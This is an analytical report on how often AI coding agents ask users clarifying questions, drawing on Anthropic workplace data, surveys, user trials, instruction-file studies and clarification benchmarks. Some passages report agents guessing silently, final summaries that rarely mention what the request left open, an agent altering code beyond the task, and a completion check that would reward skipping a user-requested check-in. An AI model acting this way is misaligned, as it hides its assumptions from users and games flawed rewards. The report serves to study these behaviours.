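By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that Anthropic's employees worked. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study behind this figure, defines both sets of hours. The agents' hours cover sessions that employees ran themselves, including the time of subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a job) but excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. The employees' hours are the number of staff multiplied by 40 hours a week. The study also drew on hiring records, staff surveys, calendars, internal messages and 17 interviews.

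The average employee therefore had 240 agent-hours a week, equal to six agents running throughout the working week. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1. Agent-hours can overstate how many agents might ask the employee a question, because they include the hours of subagents, which usually report to the agent that started them. One agent and its five subagents running for an hour count as six agent-hours.

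The ratio also doesn't show how closely people supervise. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They mostly handed over tasks whose results were easy to check. Staff probably delegate more now because models have improved greatly since then. But someone running six agents could still check everything the agents do.

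### When questions join a queue

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, a *Fortune* article (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), takes its title from one employee's complaint. When one person answers questions from several agents, the questions queue up. Suppose ten agents stop at the same moment and each needs three minutes of the user's time. The first gets its answer after three minutes and the last after 30, so the average wait is 16.5 minutes, compared with three for a single agent.

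Each question also delays the ones behind it. The ten agents wait 165 minutes in total, while nine would have waited 135. Adding a tenth question anywhere in the queue therefore adds 30 minutes of waiting, though it takes the user only three minutes to answer.

In the decision rule, this counts against asking, but a wrong guess can join the same queue. With the earlier figures (a 30% chance of a mistake that takes 20 minutes to repair), guessing takes six minutes of the user's time on average, and the question takes three. If the user deals with either one immediately, the guess keeps the other nine agents waiting longer on average, so asking is still better whether the user has one agent or ten.

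A long queue is a reason for an agent to guess if fixing a wrong guess would take little of the user's time, for instance because the agent can redo the work after a one-line correction. It is also a reason to guess if the fix can wait until the other agents are busy again.

Users might mind the queue less if they knew which questions mattered. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) quotes an Anthropic engineer's complaint that agents show as much concern about a juice box that needs opening as about a bleeding finger. If one of the ten questions is urgent but looks like the rest, the user will answer it after 16.5 minutes on average, but could answer it after three minutes if the agent marked it as urgent.

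Hochstein connects the complaint to a paper that Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues wrote over twenty years ago about making automation a "team player". One challenge they listed was that an agent must observe people to work out what they are doing and what they intend. An agent that did this could interrupt at better moments while asking just as often. Anthropic's staff have also tried having one agent sort other agents' requests, which could reduce the questions that reach a person even if the agents ask as many as before.

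People who see many permission prompts tend to approve them out of habit, so products now show fewer. A hurried user can similarly answer clarifying questions by choosing whatever the agent recommends. The question then takes the user's time without making the agent any less likely to be wrong.

### What agents are waiting for

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic waiting for human input. An agent that has finished its work also waits for human input, so the figure doesn't by itself show that agents ask too many questions. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, describes the agents as waiting for people to give instructions, confirm results or provide the next step.

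An agent can therefore spend 80% of its time waiting even if it never asks a question. It might finish a job in six minutes and then wait 24 minutes for the user to come back. Another agent might ask two questions during the same job, wait a minute for each answer, and receive its next task as soon as it finishes. That agent waits for two of the eight minutes, or 25%.

Agents can spend the same 80% of their time waiting even if the user never leaves the desk. If five agents each work for three minutes between stops, and each stop takes three minutes of the user's time, the user needs 15 minutes to answer all five. Each agent therefore works for three minutes in every 15 and waits for the other 12.

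Removing the questions might barely reduce the waiting. In Baumann and colleagues' public logs, Claude Code asks for clarification in about 3% of turns. If the five agents asked at that rate and then stopped asking, their average stretch of work would grow by about 3%, and the waiting share would fall from 80% to 79.4%. Anthropic's staff may get more questions than the developers in those logs, but questions could explain much of the waiting only if they made up a large share of all stops.

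Meetings probably cause some of the waiting. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown, and an agent that finishes during one may have to wait until the meeting ends.

The waiting may not matter much either. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does a company little harm if the work isn't urgent, but an interruption always takes up somebody's time.

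Agents can also make slow progress for reasons unrelated to people. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a 14.6-hour run in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for a phone app, while another Claude session managed them and approved their plans. The model was working for only 26% of the time, and the rest included tests, builds and idle time. Wilmers and colleagues count tool use as work, so their percentage and this one measure different things, and neither measures how many questions the agents asked.

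### Reading the output and managing the agents

Reading what agents write could take far more of people's time than answering them. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all of it. Hochstein gives the figures by department, based on a reading speed of 250 words a minute. A week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

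At 250 words a minute, a 50-word question takes 12 seconds to read, though answering it may take more thought. Engineers clearly don't read everything their agents produce, much of which is presumably code or notes on work in progress. But the estimate leaves out time for checking whether the output is right, and that reading speed is too fast for reviewing a contract.

If reading is what uses up people's attention, agents may have reason to ask more questions. Suppose an agent is writing a 5,000-word report. Answering a question about the audience would take the user a minute. If the agent doesn't ask and writes for the wrong audience, the user could spend up to 20 minutes reading before noticing the mistake, and would then have to read the new version too.

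Some evidence suggests that agents' mistakes rarely survive into Anthropic's finished code. According to PyTorchKR, the study compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same person had added to the same part of the codebase in the same month. It found no difference in how often people later deleted or reverted the two kinds. But employees may have corrected wrong guesses before adding the code, and the comparison doesn't measure the time that took.

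Employees are also spending more of their sessions on what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes writing specifications for groups of agents, building dashboards to monitor them and setting one agent to review another. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, and 华尔街见闻 places the rise between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%.

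These are shares of sessions, so they don't show how many hours people spend managing agents. An automatic classifier also judged each chat from a one-line summary. However, the April 2026 staff survey had a similar result. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), a fifth of the answers to an open question about daily work described a shift from doing the work to "managing Claudes".

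Researchers in cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that emerged in the early 1980s, would have expected this. According to Hochstein, the field's main idea is that automation changes the work people do rather than simply reducing it. Writing a specification is partly a way of answering an agent's questions before it asks them. If users do more of this, agents should ask less during a task.

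Specifications also take time to write, and the writer can't foresee everything. The developer who wanted Brotli support may not have known about the version conflict until someone looked for it. One engineer in the 2025 study said that Claude lacked much of the engineer's knowledge of the team's code, and that it was better to do the job than to perfect a prompt. A few well-chosen questions from Claude might have drawn out the same information with less effort.

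### How far other workplaces are similar

Anthropic's staff get unusually early access to new models, and one employee described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything". The company also tripled in size in a year. Few people elsewhere have as many agents to answer. Most Codex users outside OpenAI seem to run only one agent at a time, so they don't have questions from several agents waiting at once.

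Anthropic's staff also work alongside the people who train Claude, so their complaints should reach those people quickly. If user demand were enough to stop agents from asking, the agents they use should be among those that ask least. Yet they describe agents that constantly ask for their attention, although some of those requests must come from agents that have finished and need their work reviewed.

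Other companies also seem to struggle to find time for review. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to the Czech site AI Founders, in *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), the interviews covered nearly 300 uses of AI, and the bottleneck was the people who had to check the output, not the model. But these people are short of time to check finished work, and agents that guess more often could make that shortage worse.

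The person who saves time by not answering an agent's questions may not be the one who has to check the result. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), describes what interviewees called "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions sent to the IT team. The recipient may need more than ten minutes to work out what the sender wants from a message that took a few seconds to send. At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. A question might have exposed them earlier, if the model had detected that they could be out of date.

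The interviews also suggest why some employees would rather not have an agent stop halfway. One executive found that staff were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. An employee who is out can't easily answer an agent's question, and would come back to an unfinished job. But only 1% of the uses with a clear benefit gave employees more rest, while 55% raised the company's output, so most people who hand work to an agent are probably still at work, though often busy with something else.

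Anthropic reports that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles around it. A company could make answering agents' questions part of someone's job, so that the questions no longer interrupt whoever started the task. Some law firms have similarly reorganised review so that junior lawyers go through AI drafts with senior ones, mainly to develop the juniors' judgement. The senior lawyers can also correct the model's wrong guesses, but only after it has written the draft.

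## Surveys and user trials on whether people want to be asked

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. It found that 57% wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But someone who wants to be asked can still choose an agent that never asks, and AI companies may pay more attention to that choice than to a survey answer.

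People seem to want to be asked partly because of experience. The most common reason for stepping in while an agent worked, selected by 65% of respondents, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Of the people who gave that reason, 66% wanted a check-in on ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. This link probably isn't due only to some people ticking more boxes than others, because only 14 of the 70 pairings of reasons and check-ins showed a clear association.

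Ticking a box for a check-in takes no effort, though. The answers show when people want an agent to stop, but not how many stops they would tolerate or whether they would still want to be asked after leaving their desk. More than half said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, and answering a question takes little extra effort for someone who is already watching.

People may also want an agent to stop and ask, but pay little attention when it does. In the same survey, 63% said they require approval or warnings before risky actions, yet 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Approving this way can be sensible for familiar actions, and people may read a question about what they want more carefully than a permission prompt. Still, these results are a reason not to take stated wishes at face value.

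The survey covers only people who currently use agents, so it misses anyone who gave up on them because the agents asked or guessed too much. Wu and colleagues also discarded about two thirds of the 583 submissions, many because the person had rushed through the questions.

Respondents could also describe what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% wanted more reliable work, and 35% wanted to see what the agent was doing and why. The second group includes people who wanted the agent to ask instead of guessing, although Wu and colleagues don't say how many. Those people would hand over more work to an agent that asked.

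### Needless, late and scattered questions

Someone who complains about an agent's questions may not object to all of them. Suppose an agent building a booking page has six decisions to make, two of which it could settle by reading the project's files. It asks about all six, one at a time, over an hour. A user who complains might want no questions at all, or might have been happy to answer the other four in a single message at the start. If the company then makes the agent stop asking, it will guess at four decisions the second kind of user would have been happy to make.

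Most of the recorded complaints are of this narrower kind. Claude Code users objected to questions that arrived after they had left. An Anthropic engineer objected to trivial requests that looked urgent, and other developers objected when the agent asked for confirmation after they had told it to stop asking.

Interruptions scattered through a task may also make people less careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, people who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation was weak (0.22), and pressure at work could cause both. If interruptions are responsible, collecting questions into one message could help even if the agent asks just as many.

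People also distinguish between good and bad questions. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) trained a small model to ask clarifying questions about vague programming requests. They showed students 100 such requests, each with one set of questions from the trained model and one from the same model without that training. The students judged the trained model's questions to be more precise and focused in 68% of cases. They didn't have to answer any of the questions, so the study doesn't show which ones they would have welcomed in the middle of a job.

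When people want to be asked may depend on how they divide up the work. According to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026), developers who describe collaboration with an agent mostly separate the steps they do alone, the steps the agent does alone and the steps they do together. A developer who sees the work this way might welcome many questions while planning a feature but resent even one while the agent writes the tests. Wu and colleagues' survey partly fits this, since 53% of respondents gave agents high autonomy in testing but only 34% did in planning.

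However, the person accounted for about 28% of the variation in those ratings, and the type of activity for only 2%. Much of the rest may come from individuals treating particular activities differently, or from noise. Ververs and colleagues also found that developers had some preferences they gave no engineering reason for. If preferences about being asked vary as much as preferences about autonomy, an agent that asks everyone equally often will annoy some users, and complaints from one group are a poor guide to what the others want.

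### Two trials that seem to disagree

Darji and Lutellier also tested whether people prefer an assistant that asks. Ten undergraduate research assistants, with two to four years of coding experience, each compared five pairs of chat histories. Both histories in a pair began with the same vague request, but in one the assistant asked for clarification and got a reply before answering, while in the other it answered straight away. The students judged the answer that followed a question to be more precise and focused in 82% of the 50 comparisons, a better fit for the programmer's goal in 78%, more useful for achieving that goal in 80% and more correct in 66%.

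These are large margins, but the students only read finished conversations, in which a language model had written the replies to the questions. They didn't have to answer any questions themselves or wait the average of 133 seconds that the system took to produce them. The requests were also vague by design, so there was nearly always something worth asking, and the model that answered the requests was small (one billion parameters) and poor at guessing.

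The simulated replies could have biased the result in either direction. Darji and Lutellier suspect that real users would have given better replies, because the model may not have known what the person wanted. But they used a larger model for the replies, which may have added technical details that a person with a vague request would have left out. The trial shows that people value what a good answer to a question adds to the result, but it provides little evidence about whether they would stop work to give that answer.

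A trial from July 2026 seems to point the other way. For *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) recruited computer science students at two American colleges and analysed the results of 54. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board. The researchers randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that couldn't see the code and offered only short, generic snippets. Both ran on GPT-4.1, an older model. The students then answered 12 questions about their code and spent up to 20 minutes extending it with help only from the chatbot.

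Students with the agent built the game faster and more accurately but understood their code much less well, scoring more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on comprehension, which is conventionally a large effect. They recognised that their understanding was weaker, and across both groups, students' ratings of their own understanding matched their test scores reasonably well. They still preferred the agent, and one wrote, "I didn't have to think at all."

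The chatbot group's ratings show the order of preference. On a scale from 1 to 5, these students rated their agreement with four statements about future tasks:

| Preference for new tasks | Average rating in the chatbot group |
|---|---|
| Switching between agent and chatbot | 4.1 |
| The agent | 3.9 |
| The chatbot | 2.7 |
| Neither | 1.9 |

The students in this group never used the trial's agent, so their preference for agents must come from experience elsewhere. They may have been thinking of Cursor or another product, since the students in the trial had been coding with AI for 16 months on average. The option to switch was only slightly more popular than the agent, and the difference was within the margin of error. The option is also easy to agree with, because it has no downside for someone who never uses it. Still, its popularity suggests that the students didn't want an agent for everything.

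The two trials don't contradict each other, because they compared different things. Darji and Lutellier varied whether the assistant asked a question. Balepur and colleagues varied who wrote the code, and neither of their assistants was designed to ask questions. There was also little to ask about, because the students had the game's requirements in writing and on video, and about four in five of their prompts to the agent copied them. Most students also had no reason to care about understanding the code, because only 16% expected to have to change it later.

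Two students reported problems that a short question might have prevented. One complained that the agent would "change somewhere unexpected or even destroy the original functions", and the other's agent had added styling that the task didn't call for. A more careful agent might have avoided both problems without asking.

### Why choosing an agent says little about questions

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Choices are often better evidence because people have to live with them, but they reveal preferences for whole products. A person who picks an agent over a chatbot gets finished code, speed, access to the project's files and usually few questions, so the choice doesn't show which of these mattered.

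Suppose a job takes an hour with a chatbot. An agent that never asks questions does it in 15 minutes, but the user spends another five repairing a wrong guess, for a total of 20. An agent that asks first adds two minutes for the user to answer but avoids the wrong guess, for a total of 17. A person who cares only about time would rank the asking agent first, the silent agent second and the chatbot last. If only the silent agent and the chatbot are available, that person chooses the silent agent, as would someone who hates questions.

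The students could therefore prefer an agent and still want it to ask more questions. So could customers who buy an agent because its rivals are slower or less capable. A company that treats those sales as approval of everything the agent does could conclude that customers like not being asked, when they only tolerate it. To find out, the company would have to offer people the same agent with and without questions, on work they care about, and let them keep the version they prefer.

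Stated preferences may instead overstate how much people want check-ins, because asking for one on a survey form takes no effort and people may say what a careful programmer ought to say. The 57% in Wu and colleagues' survey could therefore include many who would switch the questions off within a week. The gap between what people say and what they choose doesn't by itself show which is the better guide, since surveys leave out the burden of answering questions, while many other factors also affect people's choices.

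### What Claude users hope for

The Economic Index Survey, which Anthropic linked to about 9,700 users' sessions, included people other than programmers. Respondents with the largest share of automated sessions were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their work over the next year. This held for all six aspects surveyed, including pay, job security, how meaningful the work would be and how much human contact it would involve.

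This makes it less likely that people who delegate heavily do so reluctantly. But they may delegate because they are enthusiastic about AI, or they may be optimistic because delegation has worked for them. Neither explanation requires them to dislike questions. The pattern held when Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude, a rough stand-in for enthusiasm. The automation label also depends partly on whether Claude asks anything.

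The survey ended by asking people to "dream big" about an economy shaped by AI in ten years. Over half hoped for work that people and AI do together, for careers that still matter or for new kinds of jobs. Just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some people hoped for both. They might want an agent to format a spreadsheet without asking but consult them about the budget in it. However, hopes for the economy in ten years are only indirect evidence of whether people want an agent to ask them questions during a task.

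The respondents are also an unusual group. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but not everyone completed the survey, and the analysis excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the period it covered. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. People who tried Claude, disliked how it worked and left aren't in the sample.

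Women made up 12% of the linked sample, and the automated share of their sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations. If half the respondents had been women, the average automation share would have been about 2.8 points lower (0.38 × 7.3). Women also spent more active time in chat, which Anthropic reads as a sign of closer collaboration. They may welcome an agent's questions more than men do, or they may use Claude for work that needs more discussion. A company that learns what users want mainly from its heaviest users could build an agent that suits men better.

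### Rules that people write for their agents

Instruction files avoid the problem of bundled choices. These are text files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent reads when it starts work on a project. Someone who writes "ask before you assume" in one keeps the same agent, with the same speed, and changes only its behavior. If we could count the rules that call for more questions and those that call for fewer, we would have better evidence of what users prefer than survey answers or product choices provide.

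Some people do write rules asking the model to check in. Jiang and Nam (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, studied popular open-source projects' rules for Cursor and found instructions about the model's behaviour in 36% of projects. They describe requests for clarification as a frequent practice, and quote one that begins "Always ask clarifying questions when you don't have full context". They didn't count these requests separately, so the share of projects with one could be up to 36%. At least one project, Appsmith, had rules that gave the model more independence, with instructions to choose a workflow and complete development tasks step by step.

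A much larger study, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), leaves the same gap. It checked 22,854 popular and active projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file. Of those, 79.3% had at least one rule about the agent's own conduct, but the published results don't separate rules that call for more questions from rules that call for fewer. Projects with a larger share of commits (saved changes) marked as AI-assisted had about the same proportion of rules on permission and escalation as the rest. If heavier use of agents made people want fewer check-ins, that proportion might differ, though rules that demand check-ins and rules that waive them could cancel out.

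Even a full count would need careful reading, because people write rules to change what an agent already does. If an agent seldom asks, users who want more questions have a reason to write a rule, while users who are happy with its behavior don't need one. Suppose 20% of projects had a rule requesting more questions and 2% had one requesting fewer. That would show the agent asks too little for a sizeable minority, but users in the 78% of projects with neither rule might be content or might never have thought about it.

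It is also often unclear whose preference a rule records. Zarzycki found signs in a third of the instruction sets that some of the text came from a generator, a tool or another project, or that an AI had helped create the file. A rule to ask questions might therefore be a model's suggestion that the project's owner never read closely. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) collected 12,110 files in Cursor's older format. Most came from small projects with a single maintainer, and 67.3% had not changed since their creation. Some of their rules may address faults in models that the writers no longer use.

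The popular projects keep their files more up to date, with 82% edited at least once after creation. Those edits could help test whether people want to be asked, because new models differ in how often they ask. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to ask more than its predecessors. If its users dislike that, rules telling the agent not to ask should become more common after its release. Rules telling it to ask should become rarer only if people remove those they no longer need. Zarzycki has published labels for about 340,000 statements and pointers to the files they came from, so researchers could start counting these rules. They would need to check the labels by hand, because the models that assigned them agreed with a human reader on a statement's broad subject only about half the time.

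## Experiments in which the request stays the same and the model decides whether to ask

If agents keep quiet to spare impatient users, they should ask freely when someone is waiting to answer. Researchers have tested this with simulated users who reply at once and never complain, and many models still fail to ask most of the questions they need to. This is the strongest evidence that part of the cause is in the model itself, though it doesn't show that this part came from reinforcement learning.

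### A missing detail and a user who can supply it

In these experiments, researchers take a task with complete instructions, delete some details and give the model the rest. A script or a second model plays the user, who knows the missing details and supplies each one when asked about it. The researchers count the model's questions, then test the finished work against the complete instructions. As in Gulati and colleagues' office tasks, every model interacts with the same simulated user.

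Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, deleted between one and three details from each of 419 programming puzzles. At every turn the model could either ask one question or hand in its code. On average it needed to ask 1.65 questions per puzzle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, GPT-5 asked 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3.2 asked 1.54. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, more than it needed, but many of its questions missed the deleted details.

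Newer models did little better on the same puzzles in the CONTRA experiments, where Fang and colleagues measured the share of key questions that each model asked. GPT-5.5 asked 15%, Grok 4.5 asked 16%, GPT-5-mini asked 14%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32%. All four ran at low reasoning effort, but more thinking might not have helped. In the earlier ClarifyCodeBench tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions (0.24 per puzzle) with its thinking mode on.

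Some of these missed questions may have been unnecessary. The original puzzles are public, so a model could have learned the deleted detail from its training data. In one case the researchers removed an example showing that "ABC" should become "ABCBA", but the remaining text still seems to ask for the shortest palindrome. A careful model could have solved that puzzle without asking, although the tested model got it wrong.

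In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made guessing much harder. They removed three to five details from each of 300 software and database tasks, and kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. One database request, for example, asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agents had a tool to ask a simulated human questions.

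Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing details in the database tasks and 35% in the software tasks. GPT-5.4 asked for 23% and 27%. With complete information, Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts, but when it had to ask for the missing details, it solved 39%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. The drops are large partly because an agent fails the task if it doesn't ask for even one missing detail. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of asking for each of four missing details, it would ask for all four in 13% of attempts.

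*ClarEval* reports more favourable results. It tested eleven models on 2,250 vague requests, which GPT-4o made by rewriting 750 clear programming problems. Over a conversation, GPT-5 Coder recovered 95% of the missing details, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 82% and CodeLlama-70B recovered 39%. Sonnet 4.5 therefore asked about most of the missing details in this test, but very few in ClarifyCodeBench.

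The two tests differ in ways that could explain this. *ClarEval* told every model to ask when details were missing and not to guess. Its requests also often have obvious gaps, as in "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them." Most models would notice that this doesn't say what the function should do, and few users would write such a request. The paper's breakdown by type of gap gives the same figures for two different measures, so the overall results are more reliable than the breakdown.

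### What a patient user rules out

Under the decision rule, asking one of these simulated users a question carries almost no penalty, while a wrong guess often makes the agent fail the task. An agent that weighed the two should ask whenever it had a real doubt. If it doesn't ask, the user's impatience can't be the reason, because these simulated users don't get impatient.

A model's habit of rarely asking could still have come from users. If developers trained it on the reactions of people who disliked questions, it might avoid asking them even in a test where nobody minds. These experiments measure what a finished model does, so they can't show whether it learned the habit from those reactions or because unanswered questions scored 0.

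The standing prompt, the instructions that a product or experimenter gives the model before the user's request, is unlikely to discourage questions in most of these tests, because it invites them. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from long office and software tasks, and its prompt is meant to discourage arbitrary assumptions and remind the agent that it can ask. If anything, such tests should overstate how often the same models would ask without a reminder.

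The product a model runs in is harder to rule out as an explanation. Fang and colleagues ran one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, in two coding products, and it asked 6% of the key questions in Claude Code and 8% in OpenHands. On puzzles with nothing missing, it asked at least one needless question in 5% of cases in Claude Code and 32.5% in OpenHands. Since the model was the same, the products' instructions and tools must have changed how readily it asked. *ClarEval* found a similar contrast with GPT-5, which recovered 40% of missing details in the coding tool Aider and 75% in Codex.

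A dislike of interruptions also doesn't explain why agents don't mention their guesses afterwards, since a note at the end of a finished job interrupts nobody. Fang and colleagues had Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5, make 40 changes to real Python projects and briefly explain each one. Its final messages described 70 decisions, but only three descriptions mentioned what the request had left open, and five mentioned another way to read it. But half of the requests were complete, and an agent told to be brief may leave out its doubts.

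### How far an instruction changes the asking rate

If how often a model asks questions depends on how strongly it is told to ask, changing only the instruction should change how often it asks. *Ambig-SWE* tested this with 500 reports of real software problems. GPT-4o wrote a vague summary of each report, and the agents received either the summary or the full version. Three instructions encouraged questions to different degrees. The neutral one told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check carefully before starting, and the strong one told it that success depended on having every relevant detail.

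The table gives the share of vague reports on which each model asked, with the share for complete reports in brackets.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% (8%) | 58% (10%) | 82% (3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% (0%) | 91% (24%) | 90% (36%) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% (0%) | 10% (2%) | 34% (6%) |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% (30%) | 17% (8%) | 6% (4%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% (46%) | 91% (95%) | 94% (93%) |
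| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

A few sentences of instruction encouraging questions raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's asking rate on vague reports from 19% to 91%. For a model like that, not asking is a default that a user can easily change, and a product's standing prompt could presumably reduce asking just as much. Llama 3.1 also asked more when encouraged, but it asked about complete reports just as often, so it was following the instruction without judging whether it needed more information. DeepSeek-v2 asked less the more the instruction encouraged it to ask, which neither explanation predicts.

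Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any instruction, even when the user encouraged it to. It was able to ask useful questions and use the answers, however. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a compulsory step in which the model could write only questions. It then asked about six per report, more than any other model, and solved significantly more problems than it had without answers.

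This is the clearest sign in these experiments of a habit that users' wishes don't affect. *Ambig-SWE* suggests that the way some developers train their models may be the cause, and describes Qwen 3 Coder as sticking rigidly to a routine for SWE-bench, a widely used test in which agents fix software problems with no user to consult. The requests in this experiment closely resembled that test, and even included the assurance that somebody had already dealt with the test files. The model may have learned that there is nobody to ask when a request has this format. If so, it might ask more in an ordinary session, where people write differently.

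The rates in the table could also be too low for agents that investigate first, because the researchers only looked for questions in the first three turns. All six models are now old. More importantly, every instruction in the experiment encouraged questions. To learn how much of the lack of questions in real products comes from instructions not to ask, researchers would have to add and remove those instructions while keeping the model fixed.

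### Failing to notice a gap and choosing to guess

A model can fail to ask a question because it doesn't notice that anything is missing, or it can notice and guess anyway. Only the second case looks like a lost habit of asking, because a model that doesn't notice the gap has no reason to ask.

Models seem to overlook some kinds of gap. In ClarifyCodeBench, three of the five models tested without thinking enabled asked about missing units two thirds of the time. But none asked more than 12.5% of the time about a missing rule for comparing items, such as how to break a tie. When a puzzle had two gaps, no model asked about both in more than 8% of cases. The models usually went ahead after receiving one answer.

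Models can often think of the right question when they only have to list questions. CONTRA begins by having a model list possible questions before deciding whether to ask any. Within about four rounds, each of the four models had listed most of the key questions. When the same models could choose between asking and coding, they asked only 14% to 32% of the key questions.

That doesn't show that the models were holding the questions back, since their lists also contained many pointless ones. A model that can list twenty questions may be unable to pick out the three that matter. CONTRA tries to identify those by writing programs based on two possible answers to each question and checking whether the programs behave differently. This takes far more work than simply asking, and on average it raised the share of key questions asked from 19% to only 38%.

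*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) also split the work between two agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One wrote the code while the other watched for missing information. The pair solved 69.4% of vague versions of SWE-bench problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a guide for Codex users, adds that Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.8% without asking anyone and 70.4% with complete instructions. The pair therefore made up nearly all of the loss caused by the missing details.

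The same model detected more missing information when one copy had no other task. This is what we would expect if training had taught the model to press on whenever it is writing code, but also if writing code left it less attention for gaps. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the job, while the pair asked 85% of theirs in the early and middle stages. This suggests that the single agent often found that it needed something only after it had committed to an approach.

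The pair asked questions on 69% of the tasks, about three per task, and solved 77% of the tasks on which it asked none. An agent that never asked questions solved almost exactly the same share of those tasks, so deleting details from a request doesn't always create a need for a question.

Some gaps also become visible only after the agent has looked at the data. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's access to the database and left it only the request, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. User demand should push questions towards the start of a task, but on tasks like these an agent couldn't ask most of its questions that early.

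### What the answers are worth

On programming puzzles, better questions barely improve the code. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained as little from CONTRA as GPT-5.5 did. With CONTRA, Gemini asked 44% of the key questions, up from 32%, but the share of its programs that passed the tests rose only from 56.1% to 57.3%.

Answers matter much more when the missing information is specific to one client. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, then builds the software without further help.

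| Share of tasks that passed every test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| After the agent's own questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Some of this improvement comes from the tests, which run each program with particular commands and require particular kinds of output. The agent learns some of those details only by asking, so a program could do what the client wanted and still fail because it saved its results in the wrong format. *ClarEval* has a similar problem. GPT-4o solved 9% of its vague tasks and 89% of the clarified ones, but the instructions for creating some of the vague tasks required them to be impossible to solve without asking.

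Li and colleagues told the agents to clarify critical details, so the results show that current models can ask useful questions when told to, but not whether they would do so unprompted. GPT-5.6 Luna's own questions closed 62% of the performance gap between having no contact with the client and having full information. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

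The records of the original jobs also allow a rare comparison with human freelancers. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from a client's first request came out in the first quarter of the conversation with the freelancer. Clients may have volunteered some of them, but the timing suggests that a short exchange near the start can settle many of the missing requirements.

More questions aren't always better. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different personalities. GPT-6 Astra chose to ask a question in about 35% of 370 test cases. When the researchers forced it to ask at least one question in every case, it completed about two percentage points less of the work on average and took more steps. None of the changes was clearly larger than chance. Either GPT-6 Astra already asks when it matters on these tasks, or questions a model is forced to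 ask aren't very good.

The benchmark also includes a case in which the agent was marked down for a check-in that the user wanted. A cost-conscious user told the agent to get a fixed price before sending an offer, and the agent stopped before sending it. The automatic check for task completion gave it 0 because the offer was unfinished. If a developer used that check as a training reward, the model would learn to send the offer.

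### Comparing a model before and after training

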